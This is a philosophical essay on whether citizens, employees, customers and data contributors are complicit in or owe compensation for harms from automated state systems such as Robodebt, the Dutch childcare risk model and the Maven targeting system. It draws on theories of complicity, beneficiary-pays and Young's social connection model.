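The political philosopher Avia Pasternak extended Kutz's account to states and their citizens in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021). She argues that citizenship in a democracy is typically a huge collective action in which people willingly orient themselves around the state's authority. These "intentional citizens" share inclusive authorship of the state's policies. Most are not to blame for them, but they have a duty to help repair the harm the policies cause.

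Pasternak put this in four conditions in an earlier article, which Steinhoff quotes. Applied to citizens, they are roughly:

1. The person is a citizen according to the state's own rules.
2. She is aware of being one, and this explains some of what she does.
3. She is aware of the state's goals and activities, and of how her part serves them, or at least she could reasonably be expected to know that the state does things she has not heard of.
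4. Her citizenship is not imposed on her against her will. If leaving would cost her an unreasonable amount, this cost is not the reason she stays.

An Australian who voted, filed her tax return and thought of herself as an ordinary citizen during the Robodebt years probably meets all four conditions, even if she didn't support the scheme or had never heard of it. On Pasternak's view, the group goal she takes part in is keeping the state working as a state, which includes setting its own policies, rather than carrying out any particular policy. A protester therefore also helps to maintain an authority that may do things she objects to.

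Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, tests this view on Spain in 2003. Polls found that more than 90 per cent of Spaniards rejected their government's decision to join the United States and Britain in the Iraq war, and there were vehement protests. Some of the protesters had presumably voted for the opposition. On this view, they were still inclusive authors of the war and would owe compensation for it if they generally obeyed the law and understood that voting and obeying the law helped to sustain the state. Schwenkenbecher thinks Pasternak's account is stronger for explaining why citizens cannot easily opt out, even though this will often seem unjust.

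Stilz also holds dissenters liable, whatever they think of their state. For Pasternak, citizens' actual attitudes matter, so she can exempt people who see the state as an alien force in their lives and would leave if they could. Their participation is not "genuine" because they participate only when they have to. She has in mind mainly oppressed groups and minorities, including some that want to secede. She also exempts people who cannot leave, like East Germans before 1989, and people whom a highly authoritarian state has brainwashed. Secrecy can also be an excuse if the state hides something that citizens would not accept as part of their common project.

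The exemption for alienated people could apply to Dutch parents who lost their homes and came to see the state as their enemy. Many would not have felt this way before the tax office pursued them. If they no longer identify with the state, Pasternak's view seems to release them from paying for its later wrongs against other people as well. Other parents may still feel Dutch, and they would have to pay their share, perhaps even of their own compensation. Pasternak uses international surveys of national attachment to argue that most citizens of many countries are intentional citizens. But averages are little help in identifying which citizens are alienated, and a tax office can't ask them all.

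### Objections to Pasternak

Rafanelli thinks Pasternak counts too many people as authors because Pasternak overlooks conditional support. Rafanelli imagines Claudia, an American who opposes Donald Trump's plan to ban Muslim immigrants and accepts her part in the American state only on the condition that it would not impose such a ban. She writes to members of Congress and marches every day, but the ban takes effect, and she then rejects her citizenship. Pasternak would presumably say that Claudia was an author of the ban and stopped being one of the state's authors only when she rejected her citizenship. Rafanelli thinks Claudia was never an author of the ban, since she never accepted her part in a state that would impose it. It would be odd to treat her efforts to stop the ban as proof that she was its author.

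Similarly, a Dutch voter could accept a tax office that scores claims for risk on the condition that it treats Dutch and foreign parents equally. She would then not be an author of the part of the model that used nationality, though she might be an author of the rest. Rafanelli thinks people like Claudia still owe something, but she would base their duty on Young's idea of involvement in unjust social processes.

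It would be hard to know who had really set such a condition. Pauer-Studer notes that people who fear blame tend to describe their own part as favourably as they can, and one way to do so could be to claim, after a scandal, a condition they had never mentioned before. Claudia's case is clearer because she acted on her condition while there was still something to stop.

Schwenkenbecher worries about people who exploit the state. Professional criminals and corrupt politicians rely on the rule of law for protection without meaning to support it, so they do not seem to be intentional citizens, or at least not genuine ones. They would then be exempt from the costs, just like people whom the state has oppressed. In the Dutch case, fraud by gangs helped to provoke the crackdown. If any gang leaders cared nothing for the state, Pasternak's account might exempt them from paying for a scandal they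 helped to set off, while honest taxpayers paid.

The same difficulty arises with people who feel alienated for bad reasons. Someone may believe, against plenty of available evidence, that the government invented the Covid pandemic to control the population. The mostly middle-class members of West Germany's Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, were deeply alienated from the state although it had not marginalized them. Schwenkenbecher suggests limiting the exemption to people who have taken reasonable care in judging their relationship with the state. This would help, but someone, most obviously the state, would have to decide whose alienation is reasonable.

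She also asks about citizens who obey the law out of habit or fear of embarrassment and give no thought to the state. Kutz says that a participatory intention involves reflective awareness of how one's part serves the group, while Pasternak says that citizens don't need to be continuously aware of it. A strict awareness requirement would exclude the least interested citizens, but a loose one makes it less clear that they intend anything about the state at all.

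Steinhoff objects that Pasternak confuses being a member of a group with taking part in what it does. A soldier on leave when his battalion commits a war crime did not take part in the crime, although he may meet all four conditions. Steinhoff also imagines a jury that fails to convict a serial killer because eleven jurors vote "not guilty". If the killer kills again, it would be absurd to ask the one juror who voted "guilty" to compensate the victim's family. In another example, a corporation with a private army lets people around the world join and elect its chief executive. Two women in Sudan join to vote for the least bad candidate, who wins and then invades Liberia. Steinhoff thinks the Liberians have no claim against the women, who were trying to help them.

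Pasternak can say that citizens do more than belong to the state, because they maintain its ability to act by paying taxes and obeying the law. Steinhoff would answer that this explains how they participate in the state but not how they participate in a war or a benefits scheme. This gap is real, and I don't expect an appeal to Kutz to close it, because someone who doubts that the outvoted juror is responsible will also doubt Kutz's principle. The examples are less effective against other reasons for making citizens pay, such as their ability to control the state or the benefits they get from it.

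### If the state is only its officials

Lawford-Smith has a more radical reason for thinking that most citizens are not complicit. On her view, citizens are not members of the state in the relevant sense, so its acts are not theirs. She reaches this view by asking what a group must be like to deserve blame. A group has what she calls moderate agency if it meets three conditions:

1. It has consistent goals, a procedure for giving people roles in pursuing them, and a procedure for changing them.
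2. At least two people intend the goals, the procedures and their results to guide what they themselves do.
3. The procedures have actually given these people roles.

Strong agency also requires that the group can keep its beliefs consistent over time and reach conclusions its members do not hold. Voters as a whole do badly on this test. Suppose a third of them want to keep public spending and balance the budget without cutting taxes. Another third want to keep spending and cut taxes, and accept a deficit. The rest want to cut taxes and balance the budget by spending less. Each third is consistent, but separate votes would give majorities for keeping spending, cutting taxes and balancing the budget, which cannot all be done together.

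Voters do not have moderate agency either. They may be jointly committed to something vague like the rule of law, but not to particular policies. At most, they form a weak group of the kind Kutz describes, and Lawford-Smith argues that a weak group has too little control over its choices to be a moral agent. So the state that can be to blame is the government apparatus and the people who work for it. In Australia, that is roughly 300,000 employees and elected officials out of more than 25 million people.

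Everyone who works for the state shares the blame for what it does, in proportion to their role and influence. A president is more culpable than a junior member of the cabinet, and the head of the US Border Patrol is much more culpable for border policy than a postal clerk. But the clerk has a share too, even if she disagrees with the policy. In the case of Australia's Robodebt scheme, the senior officials who ignored legal advice would bear the most blame, and a national park ranger would be among those who bear the least. An Australian who did not work for the state would not share this kind of blame, even if they had voted for the government and were delighted by the scheme.

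Pasternak finds it hard to see why a postal clerk belongs to the state and a citizen does not, since citizens also carry out the state's policies when they pay taxes and obey the law. Lawford-Smith replies that state employees choose their jobs, whereas citizens usually have no choice. Pasternak answers that many people identify with their state even though they can't leave it, and feel shame or guilt about what it does. She thinks a state could have a core of decision-makers and a periphery of citizens who are still members. Her description of how people feel is reasonable, but feeling ashamed of a policy is weak evidence of being responsible for it.

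According to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven. On Lawford-Smith's view, every federal employee shares blame for wrongs the American state commits, whether or not they use Maven. Using Maven does not in itself make someone more culpable, since people also use it to follow the weather, for example. The officers who approved the target list for 28 February would have a large share of the blame. The analyst who noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed would have a small share because he was part of the apparatus, although he seems to have done more than most to prevent the strike.

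Palantir's engineers are not state employees, but a company has roles and procedures, so it can probably meet Lawford-Smith's conditions. Its staff would then share blame for the company's own wrongs. Whether Palantir did anything wrong in the Minab case is disputed. Lepora and Goodin's categories are more useful here because they distinguish between kinds of technical work. Consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals in that harm. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses but may not be to blame for them. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system under threat of being fired is complicit, though the threat may reduce her blame.

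Google's part in Maven shows how hard it is to judge whether engineers make a difference. The company worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Palantir took over soon afterwards. The protests changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its system. On a strict difference-making view, each engineer who stayed on the project seems to have contributed nothing essential to Maven, since another company was ready to replace Google. On Kutz's view, it would not matter that someone else would have done the work.

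### Customers and people whose data trained a system

Customers have no vote in a company, and they usually want only its product. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith says that calling them complicit requires showing that they are not more than complicit, such as the main wrongdoers, and that they meet the conditions of a plausible account of complicity. She argues that Kutz's account faces an objection, and compares his account with Lepora and Goodin's.

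One purchase may change nothing, which is a problem for a causal account. A company with millions of customers does not change how it makes its goods in response to each sale. Philosophers call this the problem of causal inefficacy, and it is one reason some of them use complicity to explain what is wrong with buying from a bad company. But if complicity also requires a causal contribution, the same problem arises.

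People who subscribe to Claude help fund Anthropic, whose model also worked with Maven. One subscription almost certainly did not affect what the company sold to the Pentagon. Kutz's principle does not clearly apply either. Miriam's research made sense only in light of her funder's aims, whereas someone who uses Claude to write letters has a good reason to pay that has nothing to do with the military. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* notes that the principle is hard to apply when it's unclear whether a person is participating at all.

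Someone who acts on an AI system's output is much closer to the harm than a taxpayer or voter. If a caseworker asks a chatbot whether a mother's papers are in order and refuses her claim because of the answer, the caseworker is a direct participant and may be the main wrongdoer. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users can become unclear in such cases. Because these systems seem to reason like colleagues, users may defer to them and check their answers less carefully, even when they know that the system does not understand the case. That explains the caseworker's mistake, but she is still responsible for it.

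People can also contribute to a system unintentionally, by supplying data. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study with mock jurors, includes a scenario in which a novelist with a $100,000 book deal emails his unpublished manuscript to a few friends. He has forgotten his publisher's advice to consider links that do not allow downloads. One friend uploads the manuscript to a chatbot and asks for feedback. The company trains its system on users' uploads unless they opt out, and the new version memorizes long passages, which other users extract and post online.

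The friend's position is nearly the reverse of the taxpayer's. His contribution was large, because the system could not have memorized the passages from his copy unless he had uploaded it. But he wanted comments on a novel and did not intend to take part in training anything. Kutz's principle would therefore not make him accountable for the training, although he can still be to blame for carelessly handing over a manuscript that was not his. On Lepora and Goodin's formula, his blame for the leak depends largely on whether he knew, or should have known, that the company trained on uploads. There are reasons to blame both sides, since the friend could have opted out or written the feedback himself, and the company could have asked for explicit consent.

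Most people whose data trains a system know much less than this. The Dutch parents whose earlier childcare claims trained the tax office's risk model did not know that the office would use their forms to pick out other parents, and did not intend to help it do so. Neither account therefore gives any reason to blame them.

A harder case would be a user who knows that a company trains its model on customers' conversations and sells it to an army, but leaves the training setting on because changing it is a nuisance. She can refuse more easily than a taxpayer, so she is more responsible for what she contributes, although one person's conversations probably make no detectable difference to the model. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, she would deserve very little blame unless she shared the army's purpose. Under Lawson's version of Kutz's principle, she could deserve more if leaving the setting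 on counts as taking part.

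## Whether people who gain from a harmful system owe something to its victims

In Huseby's example, a client is not liable for her investor's secret insider trading. But suppose the trading earns her $50,000. Although she did nothing wrong and took no part in the crime, it would be shabby to keep the money once she knew where it came from, and worse if she had met the people who lost it.

The beneficiary-pays principle holds that someone who gains from a wrong can owe something to its victims even if she is innocent of it. It matters most for citizens the other arguments do not apply to. A Dutch taxpayer may not have authorized the childcare risk model or helped run it, but if the model saved the state money, she received a small share of the savings.

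### Why it might be wrong to keep a gain

In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), the political theorist Daniel Butt thinks that gaining from a wrong done to someone else is different from receiving a service you didn't ask for. He takes his title from David Hume's protest against paying a builder who had repaired his house without his consent, and he agrees with Hume about the builder. Hume argued that if he had to pay, any tradesman could go round Edinburgh mending whatever he liked and sending out bills.

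Butt imagines a woman who leaves out £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, and the gardener cuts her neighbour's hedge instead while he is on holiday. The neighbour had wanted a peacock too, and had written to the same gardener offering £1,000, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted and has the cash ready in an envelope when the woman knocks, explains what happened and asks for it. Butt reports that audiences split sharply, with some finding it obvious that the man must hand over the money and others firmly denying it.

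To persuade the doubters, Butt argues that refusing is inconsistent. If the man says the enemy acted wrongly, he is saying the swap should not have happened. He can now partly undo its effects without ending up worse off than if it had never happened. If he still refuses, he doesn't seem to mean what he says. Butt compares him to someone who condemns the bully who threw a child's ball over his fence, but keeps the ball.

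Butt's argument depends heavily on the condition that helping the victim must not leave someone worse off than if the wrong had never happened. A rich passer-by who deplores the bully could also undo some of the harm by buying the child a new ball, but the argument exempts her because she would then be poorer than if the bully had stayed at home. A critic can ask why that comparison should decide who pays, unless we already assume that the neighbour's gain is not really his. That assumption is easier to make about a ball that belongs to the child than about a slightly lower tax bill.

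Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, think that an innocent beneficiary of a wrong owes the victim something only if she keeps the harm going by holding on to her gain. She may have something, or the value of something, to which the victim still has a claim, as when a thief gives her a stolen car. Or an institution may have given her an advantage that violates the victim's claim to fair treatment by that institution. In their example, a law firm quietly makes it harder for women to win promotion. The men who rose through this system owe the women something, even though no particular woman can say that a particular man has her job.

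Other gains create no duty. Two people who meet in a café while fleeing a terrorist's bomb may start a very profitable business. They would never have met without the bomb, but they hold nothing that belongs to the injured. The test also works fairly well for software. If a bank's model marks down everyone from one district and the bank uses the money to lend more cheaply to others, the favoured borrowers are much like the promoted men. A rival bank that gains customers after the scandal is more like the pair in the café.

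Carl Knight has suggested a simpler explanation, that beneficiaries of injustice are merely lucky and that lucky people owe something to unlucky ones. Barry and Wiens reply that the man with the peacock would then owe his money to anyone who had suffered bad luck, when he seems to owe it to his neighbour.

Butt leaves open whether anyone may enforce the duty. He thinks a court would struggle to judge how much a person values a peacock, so he makes the weaker claim that a beneficiary who keeps the gain can deserve blame. He worries less about this with large groups, because it is much easier to say that a whole population has become richer or lives longer. He also thinks a democratic community may decide to hold itself liable.

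### Gains people seek and gains they cannot avoid

People can refuse some benefits of a harmful system, such as a promotion, but not others, such as a smaller national debt. Barry and Wiens think that a man who is offered a promotion and learns that his firm discriminates against women should refuse it, even if this significantly harms his career. If he accepts it anyway, they think he owes the women more than he would if he hadn't known.

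Citizens can rarely refuse what they gain from their state, and writers have mostly assumed that this makes them innocent if they did not contribute to the wrong. Goodin and Pasternak, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, argue that this is mistaken for people who intend, in certain ways, to profit from the wrong and act on that intention. An Australian in 2018 could not have declined his share of whatever Robodebt saved. But suppose he knew from the newspapers that many of the debts were false, and campaigned to keep the scheme because he wanted the tax cut he thought it would pay for. It would be hard for him to claim that he merely happened to benefit. His neighbour, who had never heard of the scheme, is innocent and would owe at most what she gained.

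It is less clear whether the *wrongdoer's* intentions matter. Butt thinks the man with the peacock has even stronger reasons to pay if his own mother swapped the notes to please him. Barry and Wiens doubt this, and cite the man who stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles in 1993 so that Steffi Graf could be number one again. They say Graf owed Seles no more than the other players who gained from her absence did. The question affects how much taxpayers might owe, because ministers often say they are acting for the taxpayer. Barry and Wiens seem to be right, since otherwise a minister could increase what taxpayers owe just by saying that a policy was for their benefit.

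The idea of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart argued for in 1955, is that people who benefit from others' cooperation should do their share in return, as someone who drinks the office coffee should take a turn making it. Philosophers have used this idea to explain why citizens should obey the law. Pasternak (2017), in *Fair Play and Wrongful Benefits*, argues that it does not apply when a state benefits its people by wronging others, for example through unjust immigration policies. She thinks citizens should hand such benefits over to the victims as compensation, much as a burglar's girlfriend who is given a stolen necklace should return it to its owner rather than repay the burglar with a favour.

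Pasternak concludes that citizens can be justified in breaking the law to meet this duty. This gives her an answer to Steinhoff's question about what people should do if their state forbids them to pay its victims, but it applies only to people who have gained something.

### How much a beneficiary owes

Butt has in mind cases where the wrongdoer cannot put things right, perhaps because she is dead or penniless. He then sets two limits on what a beneficiary owes. She need not end up worse off than she would have been without the wrong, and her duty ends once the victim has recovered. Together these limits give a formula:

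most she owes = the smaller of (gain she still holds) and (victim's loss that nobody has made good)

gain she still holds = what she has now − what she would have had without the wrong

If the second line comes out negative, she owes nothing. Where there are many beneficiaries, their payments together should not exceed the victim's loss.

The man with the peacock gained something worth £1,000 to him and his neighbour lost £1,000, so he owes her the full £1,000. If the police find the enemy and make the enemy repay £600, he owes the remaining £400. If he would never have paid more than £200 for a peacock, he owes at most £200, and if nobody finds the enemy, his neighbour bears the other £800.

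People who have innocently arranged their lives around a gain may have a defence against repaying it in full, which lawyers call "change of position". Barry and Wiens describe a man who comes home to a newly paved driveway and a note saying it is a present from a friend. He spends the $2,000 he had saved for the driveway on a holiday. But his neighbour had paid for the work, and an enemy had switched the house numbers. Barry and Wiens think the man should still pay something, perhaps what he would have been willing to spend on a holiday if he had paid for the driveway himself. They would not allow this defence if he had suspected that something was wrong with the present.

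For government software, the hard part is deciding whether "without the wrong" means without the software or with a lawful version of it. Butt's argument suggests comparing with the lawful version, because someone who condemns a wrong wishes only that the wrong had not happened. Barry and Wiens are warier of this kind of comparison. They say that if a third party's bribe wins a firm a government contract, the firm cannot keep the contract just because it would have won anyway, and must at least accept a fresh round of bidding. This is a good rule for contracts, which a rival might have won, but it is less useful for savings spread over all taxpayers, because there is no competition to run again.

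### Robodebt's savings

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the government budgeted for Robodebt to save 4.772 billion dollars between 2014–15 and 2021–22, or about 190 dollars for each of Australia's 25 million people. The scheme saved an estimated 406 million and cost an estimated 971 million to set up, run, suspend and wind back, including incidental costs such as legal fees.

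When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented the commission's report, he gave the net cost as about 565 million dollars. He noted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* that the commission did not try to measure the wider costs to society. By the formula, the average Australian lost about 23 dollars, or more if the savings figure does not already allow for the refunds. On the beneficiary-pays principle, then, the public as a whole has no gain to hand over.

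The government did hold other people's money for a while. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, found that the state pursued about 381,000 people for almost 752 million dollars. Victims had a claim to whatever they had paid, regardless of what the scheme cost to run. By July 2023, the state had written off or refunded 1.7 billion dollars of debt and paid 112 million in interest.

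Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that 54 per cent of those who received interest payments from the class action got less than 300 dollars, and a quarter got less than 50. These sums could hardly make up for months of fear, let alone for a suicide. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, said the royal commissioner had thought a general compensation scheme was not feasible because people had suffered such different harms. If Australians owe these victims more, it cannot be because Australians profited from the scheme. Huseby's fallback rule does not require a profit, because it is based on who can afford to pay and who could restrain the state.

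A few people did profit from Robodebt. Money magazine reports that private debt collectors earned 11.6 million dollars from it, and that some people called for them to hand the money back. Their gain, as the formula defines it, is smaller than their fees because they had to pay for wages and offices. But unlike the man with the peacock, they were hardly innocent, since they were paid to pursue false debts. It is also unclear whom they should repay. In Barry and Wiens's account, if the government compensates the victim of a theft, someone who holds the proceeds may owe the money to whoever bore the cost of the compensation. By that reasoning, the collectors might now owe part of their fees to taxpayers.

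The governing parties may also have gained. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, welfare savings announced in December 2016 contributed significantly to the parties' plan for a balanced budget. A reputation for careful management can help a party win an election, but the party cannot transfer that benefit to a student who received a false debt notice.

Fair play offers a good argument for a public duty to help pay for a welfare system's honest errors, but it fits Robodebt badly. Australians benefit from having a welfare system, which needs checks, and any system of checks will make mistakes. Perhaps those who benefit should share the cost of those mistakes, as members of a sports club share the cost of repairing a leaking roof whether or not they were in the building. But Australia's welfare system had operated without Robodebt before 2015, so the scheme's law-breaking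 was not a necessary part of having one.

### When a system does save money

Suppose a country has ten million taxpayers and its benefits agency buys a model that recovers 100 million euros of genuine overpayments a year. The model costs 20 million to run. The law requires a caseworker to telephone each family before stopping its benefits, but the agency skips the calls, which would have cost 25 million and prevented the errors. As a result, it wrongly cuts off 2,000 families, who lose 15,000 euros each, or 30 million in all. The agency then refuses to compensate them.

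Compared with having no model, taxpayers are 80 million euros better off. That is more than the 30 million the families lost, so taxpayers owe the full 30 million, or three euros each. Compared with using the model lawfully, which would have saved 55 million, taxpayers are only 25 million better off. They then owe 25 million, or 2.50 euros each, which leaves every family 2,500 euros short of full compensation.

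The second comparison follows Butt's reasoning more closely, but its results are odd. If the telephone calls had cost only one million euros, taxpayers would owe only one million. The public would therefore owe less when an agency skips a cheaper precaution, although skipping a cheap precaution is usually the worse wrong. The gain from a wrong is a poor guide to how much repair the victims need. It may still be a reasonable minimum for the public's contribution, with the rest coming from the agency's other sources of liability.

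If the agency makes every call and the model still makes mistakes, the basic beneficiary-pays principle does not cover them, because nobody has done wrong. Butt suggests extending it to losses that people cause without fault, such as those from some historic greenhouse gas emissions, and even to plain bad luck, though he thinks the reasons to pay would be weaker. Couto argues that anyone who accepts one common argument for strict liability, which makes people pay for harms they caused without fault, has strong reason to accept a parallel argument for making those who gain pay. This extension may be more useful for AI systems than the original principle, since it would apply in a responsibility gap. The United States already does something like this for vaccines. Since 1988 it has compensated people injured by vaccines from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine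 prevents. The people who gain from vaccination thus pay for those it harms, and nobody has to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

### When a system saves lives

Suppose a hospital network launches software that detects sepsis early and saves 100 patients a year. The developers skipped six months of testing on people with sickle-cell disease, and five patients with the disease die in the first six months because the software misreads their blood results. Most of the people the software saves owe nothing for these deaths, since a properly tested version would have saved them too. But the fifty or so patients it saved in those first six months would have died if the hospital had waited for the testing.

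No payment could be larger than what the fifty patients gained, so only the families' loss limits what they owe. But it would be wrong to bill fifty recovering patients for five deaths. They did not choose the launch date, some of them may be poor, and doctors usually cannot tell which patients would have died without the alarm. The formula gives only the most that a person could owe, and her actual share depends on other considerations. It seems fairer to spread the cost over everyone the network serves, since they all had some chance of being among the fifty.

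### Security, untraceable gains and victims who also gain

Governments often defend military AI by saying it makes their own people safer. People disagree bitterly about whether the war on Iran made Americans safer, and Butt's view of individual duties is that each person should judge for herself whether she benefited. An American would then owe something if she thinks the war made her safer, and nothing if she thinks it made her less safe.

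Bombing the school in Minab did not make Americans safer, even if the war did. The children were killed at least partly by a wrongful failure to check the target, which saved the United States time and salaries. At $150,000 each, the nine jobs that Central Command had cut from its team for preventing civilian harm would have cost $1.35 million a year, less than half a cent per American. That sum would be insulting as compensation for the deaths, so any serious duty to the families has to rest on something other than gain.

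Money is also hard to follow once it reaches the treasury. If an unlawful system saves 25 million euros, nobody can say whether the money paid for a bridge or a tax cut. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* notes that any theory in this area must explain what it means for a benefit to come "from" an injustice. Barry and Wiens borrow a partial answer from the law of tracing. If a thief with assets worth B steals a car worth J, the car's owner can claim J out of the total, B + J, whichever particular assets the thief still has. Similarly, a state that wrongly collects a family's money owes the family that amount out of its whole budget. But the rule does not show which citizens gained, and the more steps between the treasury and a household, the more the household resembles the couple in the café.

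Victims of a harmful system can also benefit from it. In the hypothetical benefits case, each of the 2,000 families gets a few euros of the saving but has lost 15,000 euros, so it has no net gain and owes nothing. But if the state compensates the families from general taxes, each pays about three euros towards its own compensation. An office could correct this by rounding the payments up.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis software saves a woman's life, and a year later its billing software wrongly sends debt collectors after her. She may still claim every euro the billing system cost her, even if the hospital replies that its software has benefited her on balance. Barry and Wiens give a reason why the benefit doesn't cancel her claim. If the theft of a man's car led by chance to a meeting that changed his life for the better, he could still demand the car back, because the theft itself would remain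 unrepaired.

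## Whether taking part in an unjust system creates a duty to change it

The arguments about authorization and benefit imply that the public owes compensation, and the arguments about complicity imply that it deserves little or no blame. These arguments give an ordinary voter little to do. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, who died in 2006, asked instead what people should do to change a system that harms others when they take part in it but none of them controls it.

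Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, called her answer the social connection model. People are responsible for an injustice, she argued, if their actions contribute to the social processes that produce it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular person. They need not be at fault, and they don't owe repayment on this ground. Their responsibility is forward-looking, and consists in joining others to change the process. She meant this to supplement the usual "liability model", in which we look for whoever caused a harm and then punish them or make them pay. (Her "liability" covers blame as well as the duty to repair.)

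### The garment industry

Young's main example is the clothing trade. Most people who sew cheap clothes are women, and some are girls of 13 or 14. In busy seasons they typically work 10 to 16 hours a day, often for less than the legal minimum wage, and a worker who tries to form a union risks losing her job or worse. Wages are usually a small part of the shop price, often under 6 per cent.

Activists told shoppers and universities in rich countries to take responsibility for these conditions. Many people found this absurd, since the factory owners were plainly the ones mistreating the workers. Young describes one supply chain to explain why the activists had a point. J.C. Penney, an American department store, bought clothes from an importer, which passed the orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, who divided the work among small factories, which passed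 some of it to people sewing at home. Everyone in such a chain has an excuse, and some of these excuses are partly true. The factory owner says that a competitor would undercut him if he paid more, the exporter is under pressure from the buyer, and the government fears that strict labour laws would drive investors away.

An owner who breaks the labour law should still face punishment, and a government deserves blame if it could enforce the law but doesn't. But Young thinks punishment alone leaves the cause in place, because when one factory shuts, two more are likely to open somewhere else. She calls the workers' situation a structural injustice, meaning that many people's actions, mostly within accepted rules, combine to put a large group under a constant threat of domination or deprivation while others gain power or wealth. To change this, people have to question things they normally take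 for granted, such as companies caring more about advertising than about the people who make the clothes.

A shopper who refuses to buy any garment she suspects was made under unjust conditions will not, on her own, change conditions in a single factory. Young therefore holds that people can meet their responsibility to change an unjust system only by acting together, for instance by persuading others, supporting workers who want to organize, or pressing governments and big buyers. In April 2003 Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

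The Dutch childcare scandal was partly structural in Young's sense. Much of the harshness came from reporters, politicians, judges and officials doing their jobs as usual, and a voter who assumed that a claimant with a missing receipt was probably a cheat helped make it seem normal. On Young's model, that voter shares a responsibility to help change the rules and the suspicion behind them, whether or not she owes the parents money. Pasternak and Lawford-Smith disagree about whether citizens are members of the state, but Young's model applies either way, because people can contribute to a process without belonging to the organization that runs it.

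The model fits less well where officials broke the law, as they did with the nationality input and with Robodebt.

### How much each person should do

Most people are connected to far more injustices than they could ever work on. In a talk that the Carnegie Council summarized, Young offered four guides to deciding where to put one's energy. Applied to clothing, they come to this:

- Power: those who can influence the process should do more. A large retailer can change conditions at its suppliers, and a single customer can't.
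- Privilege: those who do well out of the system should do more too, even if they have little power over it. Comfortable shoppers gain from cheap clothes and could afford to pay a little extra.
- Interest: the workers have the strongest reason to want change. They also know the factories and one another, so they share the responsibility.
- Collective ability: people who already belong to a union, a church or a student group can act together more easily than strangers can.

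The guides don't specify how much each person should do, and they leave a good deal to individual discretion. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Responsibility for Justice*, the book Young left unfinished, notes that people may still face criticism for doing too little or doing something that doesn't work.

In the Dutch case, ministers and members of parliament had the most power, and Omtzigt and Leijten used theirs. Families who received the allowance without trouble were privileged. Newspapers and unions had collective ability. The accused parents had the strongest interest, but applying Young's guides to them is uncomfortable. A mother fighting debt collectors has little time to campaign, and telling her that she shares responsibility for changing the system sounds like blaming her. Young replies that she isn't blaming anyone, and that people who cannot organize freely need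 better-off supporters to publicize their complaints and give them material help. She also considers it paternalistic to treat people only as victims.

In *The future of AI in our hands* (2021), the philosopher Erik Persson and the political scientist Maria Hedlund, both at Lund University, ask whether individuals must help to steer AI in a good direction. They borrow five principles from the debate on climate change: effectiveness, ability, desert, equality and need. The first three put most of the responsibility on companies, governments and people who work on AI, since they can do the most about its risks and also create most of them.

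In climate policy, need is usually a reason for poor countries to carry less of the burden. Persson and Hedlund think applying this to AI could backfire, because a group with less responsibility for a technology may also end up with less influence over it. They would rather give vulnerable groups more responsibility and more influence, partly because involving a wider range of people would probably spread AI's risks and benefits more equally.

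They argue that responsibility without influence makes no sense. It would be irrational and unfair for an association's annual meeting to make the board responsible for the finances but bar it from deciding anything about money. So if we tell people that they share responsibility for how a welfare office uses AI, we have to give them a say in it, and perhaps help them learn what they need to know. This is a good reason to give foreign residents of the Netherlands more influence over systems like the risk model. But calling them responsible does not give them a vote in national elections, and until someone with power gives them a real say, it seems wrong to expect much of them.

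### The people who label the data

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies Young's model to AI and combines it with the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea of co-responsibility. Apel thought that people who can argue with one another share a responsibility, prior to any particular job or duty, to discover problems, bring them into public discussion, and make sure that somebody gets the task of solving them. For example, before a ministry can put an official in charge of testing a welfare model, someone has to notice that the model needs testing. The official then has her own responsibility for the testing, which co-responsibility does not replace.

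Buddeberg argues that being responsible means being ready to justify our actions to the people they affect. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act create particular duties, but she thinks citizens still have to discuss whether the standards behind the law are right, for instance how it balances fundamental rights against innovation. Apel explains why everyone should take part in that discussion, and Young explains which injustices participants should look for and how they are connected to those injustices.

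Buddeberg's main evidence comes from *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant based on years of field research. AI companies need people to label images and text so that models can learn from them, and much of this work goes to East Africa and South-East Asia. The workers often have very short contracts, long hours, constant surveillance, and pay at or below what they need to live on. The book also describes harassment and child labour. Because the work needs little equipment, companies can easily move it to another country, which makes complaining risky. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual texts for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home less than two dollars an hour.

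Fieldwork like this is good evidence that such conditions exist and of how they come about, but not of how common they are. Buddeberg finds the resemblance to Young's sweatshops striking, but she notes two differences. First, very few AI users know about the annotators, because the companies deliberately hide them, whereas buyers of cheap clothes usually have some idea. Second, most people in rich countries could do without another cheap shirt, while AI is becoming nearly impossible to avoid and may do real good, for instance by helping doctors diagnose diseases earlier.

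A welfare office that uses a language model is connected to the annotators who helped train it in much the same way as a city that buys uniforms is connected to the people who sew them. So AI used on the public's behalf can involve the public in an injustice even if the system never makes a mistake about anyone's benefits.

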